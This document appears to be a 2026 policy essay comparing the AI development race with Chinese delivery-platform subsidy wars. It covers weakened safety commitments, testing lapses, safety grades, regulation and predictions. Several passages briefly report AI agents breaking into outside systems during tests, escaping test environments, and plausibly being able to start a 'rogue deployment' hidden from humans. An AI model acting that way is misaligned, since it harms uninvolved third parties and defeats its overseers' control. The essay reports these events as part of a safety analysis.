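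According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews models of this kind, a high hazard rules out permanent racing, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once. Firms that keep choosing can respond to each other, so each needs to see whether the other is still holding back. The food delivery companies faced this problem in August 2025, when each promised to limit discounts but none could easily check on the others.

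People don't always behave as such models predict, so *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested volunteers. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices depended on their appetite for risk, how the first rounds had gone, what the other player did and the fear of falling behind. Because the experimenters created the race, the study is useful evidence that a race can cause recklessness. But the players risked very little, and unlike managers at an AI developer, they didn't have to answer to colleagues, lawyers and regulators.

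### What developers now promise

Anthropic changed its safety policy with its rivals in mind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older version, which set levels of capability and the safety measures that each required. Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the measures in place before its models reached the next level, but it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

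Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company will do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen.

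An appendix lists promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
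| Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors close behind, at least one with weak safety measures | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

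The last row is the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, and is probably the most likely situation. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise in the second row. As a safeguard, the policy requires approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose.

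The change can be defended because a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which it didn't have to do before. But the old promise would have bound Anthropic when it was most tempted to break it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

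The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which researchers and advocates graded nine developers, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies cited conditions about competitors.

### Lapses in testing and monitoring

Developers usually remove some safeguards when they test what a model can do. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said in a briefing that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing might have contributed to some of the 2026 break-ins, but didn't name a particular case. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off.

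Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in four separate tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner built all four tests. Staff told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records for such incidents, relying on an AI agent to get the results out quickly. That search missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August.

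Another, much longer lapse ran from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report, in which it also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

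The independent evaluator METR reviewed that estimate in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some evidence missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. If they are right, the models' limited abilities are doing more than safety work to prevent a disaster, and developers are racing to make models more capable.

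In November METR also examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 8 July, a week before the date the risk report covers, Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research. The revised threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough that overall progress stays constant.

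Some safety reports are late or missing. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that some tests in that round left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. These lapses are minor compared with those of Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had published no full safety framework by the summer of 2026.

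Several safety staff have left AI developers. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. People who resign in protest are rarely neutral, but unlike outsiders, they have seen how managers weigh launch dates against warnings.

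### Who does better and who does worse

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in three of those areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
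| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

The three companies with the best grades are among the leaders of the race, and none of the lowest-graded companies are. This fits the experiment in which players who feared falling behind took more risks. But leaders also have more money and staff for writing safety documents, and more than a quarter of the indicators concern what a company tells the public. The institute campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, and several members of its panel want stricter rules, so its grades may be harsher than others would give, and the order of the companies is more informative than the letter grades.

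xAI and Mistral also failed, so Chinese developers don't form a separate group. The panel thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiatives. Alibaba's spending on meal subsidies shows that it could afford to write a safety framework.

### Evidence of restraint

Developers have also held models back. Anthropic has an unreleased model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to sell. It also judged its Mythos system too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, after the system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described extra monitoring and security after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. OpenAI paused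 training twice in three months after its agents escaped from test environments.

Some of this restraint came from the government. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Keeping a model from customers also doesn't remove the risk if staff use it inside the company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge.

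*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and kept no veto over what they published about risk. No Chinese platform gave outsiders comparable access during the subsidy wars, and Pinduoduo's staff shut a door on an inspector. But outside testing of AI models still depends on the developer's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

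### How far the platform shortcuts match

| Platform shortcut | Nearest counterpart at AI developers | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Listing food shops without checking their licences | Running models without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions | A clerk can look up a licence in minutes, but no test can confirm that a model is safe |
| Software that shortened couriers' deadlines when some couriers rode faster | Developers that loosen their promises because competitors go ahead without them | Couriers had to accept the deadlines, while developers write their own policies |
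| Didi's growth targets, with reportedly none for reducing deaths | Developers that speed up research before they can rule out misalignment | Anthropic publishes safety goals and estimates of risk, as Didi did not |

Skipping licence checks is the closest match to skipping safety tests in one respect, because customers can't see either shortcut. A person chatting with Claude doesn't know which tests Anthropic ran. The comparison is weakest on cost, because checking licences would have been cheap, whereas METR's reviewers doubt that Anthropic's current methods would detect a serious problem. More spending would help only if researchers knew what to look for.

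Unsafe AI can also harm people who don't use it. A customer who buys a bad meal usually notices within days and can complain, but Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test when the agents broke in. If a contractor had used Claude to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have used the model, just as the neighbours harmed by a lenient car inspection station may not be its customers.

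Chinese regulators also had time to learn from their mistakes, and raised the penalties for failing to check licences only after years of small fines. After the worst AI accidents, regulators might not get a second attempt, and no fine could make up for the harm. A developer that caused such an accident might not survive to pay the fine, and by the reasoning of *Strategic Preemption* it would expect to suffer much the same harm if a competitor caused the accident.

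### Competition, ignorance or haste?

Competition has affected what Anthropic promises and what it tells the public. The company gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions.

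Even Anthropic's dropped promise may have an explanation other than competition. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. It may have doubted that it could meet its own requirements in time and cited "heightened competition" because that was easier to admit. The two explanations overlap, since a company with no competitors could have taken as long as it needed to meet its requirements.

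The evidence that competition caused the lapses themselves is weaker. Anthropic's break-ins followed a partner's configuration error and a normal testing practice, which suggests ignorance of the danger more than pressure to launch. The missing filters look like an oversight, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue had little to gain by switching them off for contractors. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because of haste, but the company was hurrying to disclose the break-ins, not to beat a competitor. The panel reported that Mistral's leaders play down the most extreme risks and sometimes dismiss them, and a developer that doesn't believe in a danger will take too few precautions even without competition.

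ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown. Competition could explain the acceleration, but so could new AI tools, which make research faster even if no one decides to hurry.

A before-and-after comparison like those in the car inspection studies is possible for AI. If competition shortens testing, developers should test for fewer days when a rival has just released a better model, and the difference should be largest for tests that customers never hear about. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, although developers must know how long they tested each model.

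## How an AI race might end

The Chinese platform wars ended in mergers, bankruptcies, sales to richer companies and a truce. All four are possible among AI developers, but some are much less likely than others, and not all would leave the more careful companies in business.

### Merger

Didi and Uber had at least four large investors in common, and the leading AI developers share even bigger ones. Amazon and Google, which both sell rival models, have together held about 28% of Anthropic since it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 and agreed a month later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler (2026), *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*,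 argues that the investors are hedging in case their own AI disappoints. He thinks they stop short of taking control only because that would alarm regulators.

Investors that also supply AI developers have less reason to want a truce than Uber's and Didi's investors had. Ride subsidies went to passengers and drivers, so a fund that owned part of both companies lost money. Much of what AI developers spend goes back to their investors as payment for chips and computing. Suppose an investor owns 10% of each of two developers, each developer spends an extra $1 billion on computing, and neither gets ahead. The investor loses $200 million on its shares. But if it supplies half of that computing at a 40% profit margin, it earns $400 million. A direct rival can also profit this way. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, among the companies that supply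 Anthropic, invest in it or host its computers.

Antitrust law is also a bigger obstacle than it was for Didi, which claimed that Uber China's revenue was too low for a merger review. American companies must report nearly every merger worth more than about half a billion dollars before completing it, whatever their revenue. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion by Lichtenberg's figures, and OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A merger between them would be about 70 times as large as Didi's deal with Uber China, and the government would very probably sue to stop it.

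OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic about a merger in November 2023, just after they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but Anthropic turned them down, according to press reports at the time. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. That promise has not been tested. The chance that two of the three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) merge before the end of 2028 is probably below 5%.

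### Attrition

The developers with the least money have dropped out first, as in the group-buying war. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up competing at the frontier in 2024. In China, 01.AI stopped in early 2025 pursuing the largest models.

The leaders can last much longer. OpenAI's forecasts implied that its March 2026 cash would run out in late 2027, but Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion more, enough to last into 2028. Altman has postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until the company can "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares OpenAI from daily judgement by stock market investors but leaves it dependent on its next funding round, as ofo was. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, so the 801 million it had proposed to sell would have raised about $66 billion.

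Google, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and SpaceX can all fund AI from their other businesses, so a long war of attrition is more dangerous for OpenAI and Anthropic. Losing either company would be bad for safety if the Future of Life Institute's safety grades are a fair guide, since both scored higher than Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

A failing developer could also be dangerous in a way that a failing bicycle company was not. Xiaoming's bicycles fetched 12 yuan each as scrap, but a bankrupt developer's best model might be its most valuable asset. Creditors would want to sell it to the highest bidder, who might have no safety team.

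### Sale to a larger company

xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk already controlled both, so the deal removed no competitor, but it gave xAI a richer owner to cover its losses, much as Meituan did for Mobike. xAI still got an F from the Future of Life Institute that year.

The developers that gave up in 2024 effectively sold themselves through deals that were not formally acquisitions and so could avoid a normal merger review. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models, and hired its founders and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for about $2.7 billion, and Amazon hired Adept's founders. Britain's competition authority still treated Microsoft's deal as a merger, but cleared it. Mustafa Suleyman, an Inflection founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, says that "there is no path forward without regulation", according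 to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Large companies will probably absorb more small developers, whose staff and models are worth more to them than to investors who doubt the developers can catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic are too expensive for almost any buyer, and the few companies that could afford them would face the same antitrust objections as a merger.

### Truce

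Food delivery companies cut their subsidies after their quarterly profits more than halved. AI developers have no such reason to stop, since the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic were growing by almost half in a quarter. They might instead agree to a truce because they fear their own products.

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

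On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was just a bid for "regulatory capture".

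At the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Like the promises that the Chinese delivery companies made in August 2025, it set no penalty for breaking it.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) was more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

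Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait itself and may lengthen it. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This partly meets Sacks's dare. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the promise is hopelessly small. If dangerous AI were six generations of models away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, and even that is an upper estimate because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

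Unlike the delivery companies' pledges, the waiting period could be checked, because an evaluator with access to a developer's records could see when training ended and whether staff then used the model for research. The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that it covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Those limits would be much harder to check than a waiting period.

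Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after the November essay, arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. He has a point about audits and embedded evaluators. If they cost $100 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.15% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while many startups earn less than $100 million. Exempting small developers would solve this, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

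His charge applies much less well to the speed limit. The company with the best model gains most from using it immediately in research, so it loses most by waiting, and a rival that is catching up might not have to wait at all. By contrast, the return to normal commercial judgement that Meituan called for would have stopped rivals from winning more of its customers. Karpf (2026) objects more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the head of the winning company shouldn't decide the pace, though he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

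Amodei also believes competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI researchers understand safety practices and have several employers to choose from. JD.com's offer of social insurance put similar pressure on Meituan to treat couriers better. But customers can't see most safety work, and recruits can judge only the practices they hear about before they join.

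### The antitrust lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

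The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising one essay on the same day is weak evidence of one. If they can prove it, good intentions won't be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that this couldn't justify an agreement not to compete.

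A law passed by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking for one (AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible. Chinese regulators didn't face this problem because they called in the three delivery companies themselves and asked for a joint promise.

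### Two companies that kept a secret

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models can't help people develop cryptographic attacks. Both will replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

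This is a small working example of restraint between rivals that had cooperated before. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for safety problems, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes.

But the cryptography case was unusually easy. Each company would have suffered if attackers had learned the methods, there was only one government to tell, and neither lost customers by keeping quiet. Neither promised to stop improving the models that found the weaknesses. The announcement also followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), so both companies had an interest in calming people down.

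### Washington and Beijing

China's market regulator could summon Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com on the same day, fine any of them and rewrite the rules for all three, but no authority has that power over both OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The American government can already hold back American models, as it did with GPT-5.6. Its export controls also led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A permanent law is less certain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and many members want AI rules, but any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

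Amodei acknowledges that American developers can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is six months and the Chinese developers don't slow down. If each wait delays the next model by its full length, 90-day waits would use up the lead in two generations of models, 60-day waits in three, and 14-day waits in about 13.

The two governments have agreed on very little that would change this calculation. In September 2026 they announced regular talks on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. In November Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said the leaders had agreed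 to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no written statement containing that agreement. A hotline may help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

Chinese regulators have done more to regulate chatbots than to slow the AI race. Since 2023, companies have had to assess the security of public chatbots and register them, partly to keep out politically forbidden content. Rules on humanlike chatbots followed in July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, watch for emotional dependence and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. American attorneys general are suing over similar harms. These Chinese rules don't restrict how quickly a company may train a more capable model.

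Beijing could probably slow its own developers faster than Washington could, because Alibaba and Tencent have learned the consequences of ignoring a regulator. But Beijing has little reason to do so while Chinese models are behind.

### Predictions

The percentages are rough judgements of how likely each outcome is if its condition is met.

| If this happens | Then expect | Case behind it | Confidence |
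|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gets a year or more ahead | No large improvement in its safety checks for two years without outside pressure | Hitch, after Didi bought Uber China | 75% |
| A developer that depends on investors has less than six months' cash | It cuts safety work before it cuts model training | ofo's deposits | 65% |
| A richer company buys a developer with poor safety grades | The grades stay poor for at least a year | xAI | 65% |
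| The White House accord stays voluntary | At least one signatory loosens its promises within a year and blames competition | The delivery companies' pledges, and Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | 80% |
| A law sets duties that inspectors can check in a company's records, with fines that grow with its revenue | The large developers comply and keep racing | Exclusivity in 2021, licence checks in 2026 | 75% |
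| The United States imposes waits of 60 days or more and China doesn't | Washington shortens or suspends them within two years | Meituan, which couldn't safely cut its coupons alone | 60% |
| One developer's AI causes an accident that kills people | That developer pauses for weeks and its rivals continue | Didi's one-week suspension of Hitch in May 2018 | 70% |

The prediction about a single winner could fail because an AI disaster might harm the developer's own managers, whereas the dangers of Didi's Hitch service fell on passengers. Anthropic has also promised to delay a highly capable model if the company is far ahead of its rivals and can't show that the risk is contained. Didi made no such promise in 2016, but it had two years without a strong rival in which to fix its complaints desk.

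The prediction about compliance is limited because inspectors can't confirm that a model is safe. They can only confirm steps such as running a test or waiting 60 days, as they can confirm that a restaurant's licence is real. A law of this kind would stop careless omissions, such as running 133 million chats without a filter, but would do much less about dangers nobody has thought to test for.

Confidence in the last prediction isn't higher because of Didi's second suspension, which lasted almost 15 months and during which inspectors also examined Didi's rivals. OpenAI paused training twice, neither time after a death. After one fatal accident, a government might stop every developer under its authority without waiting for a second, though this would only affect developers on its own side of the Pacific.
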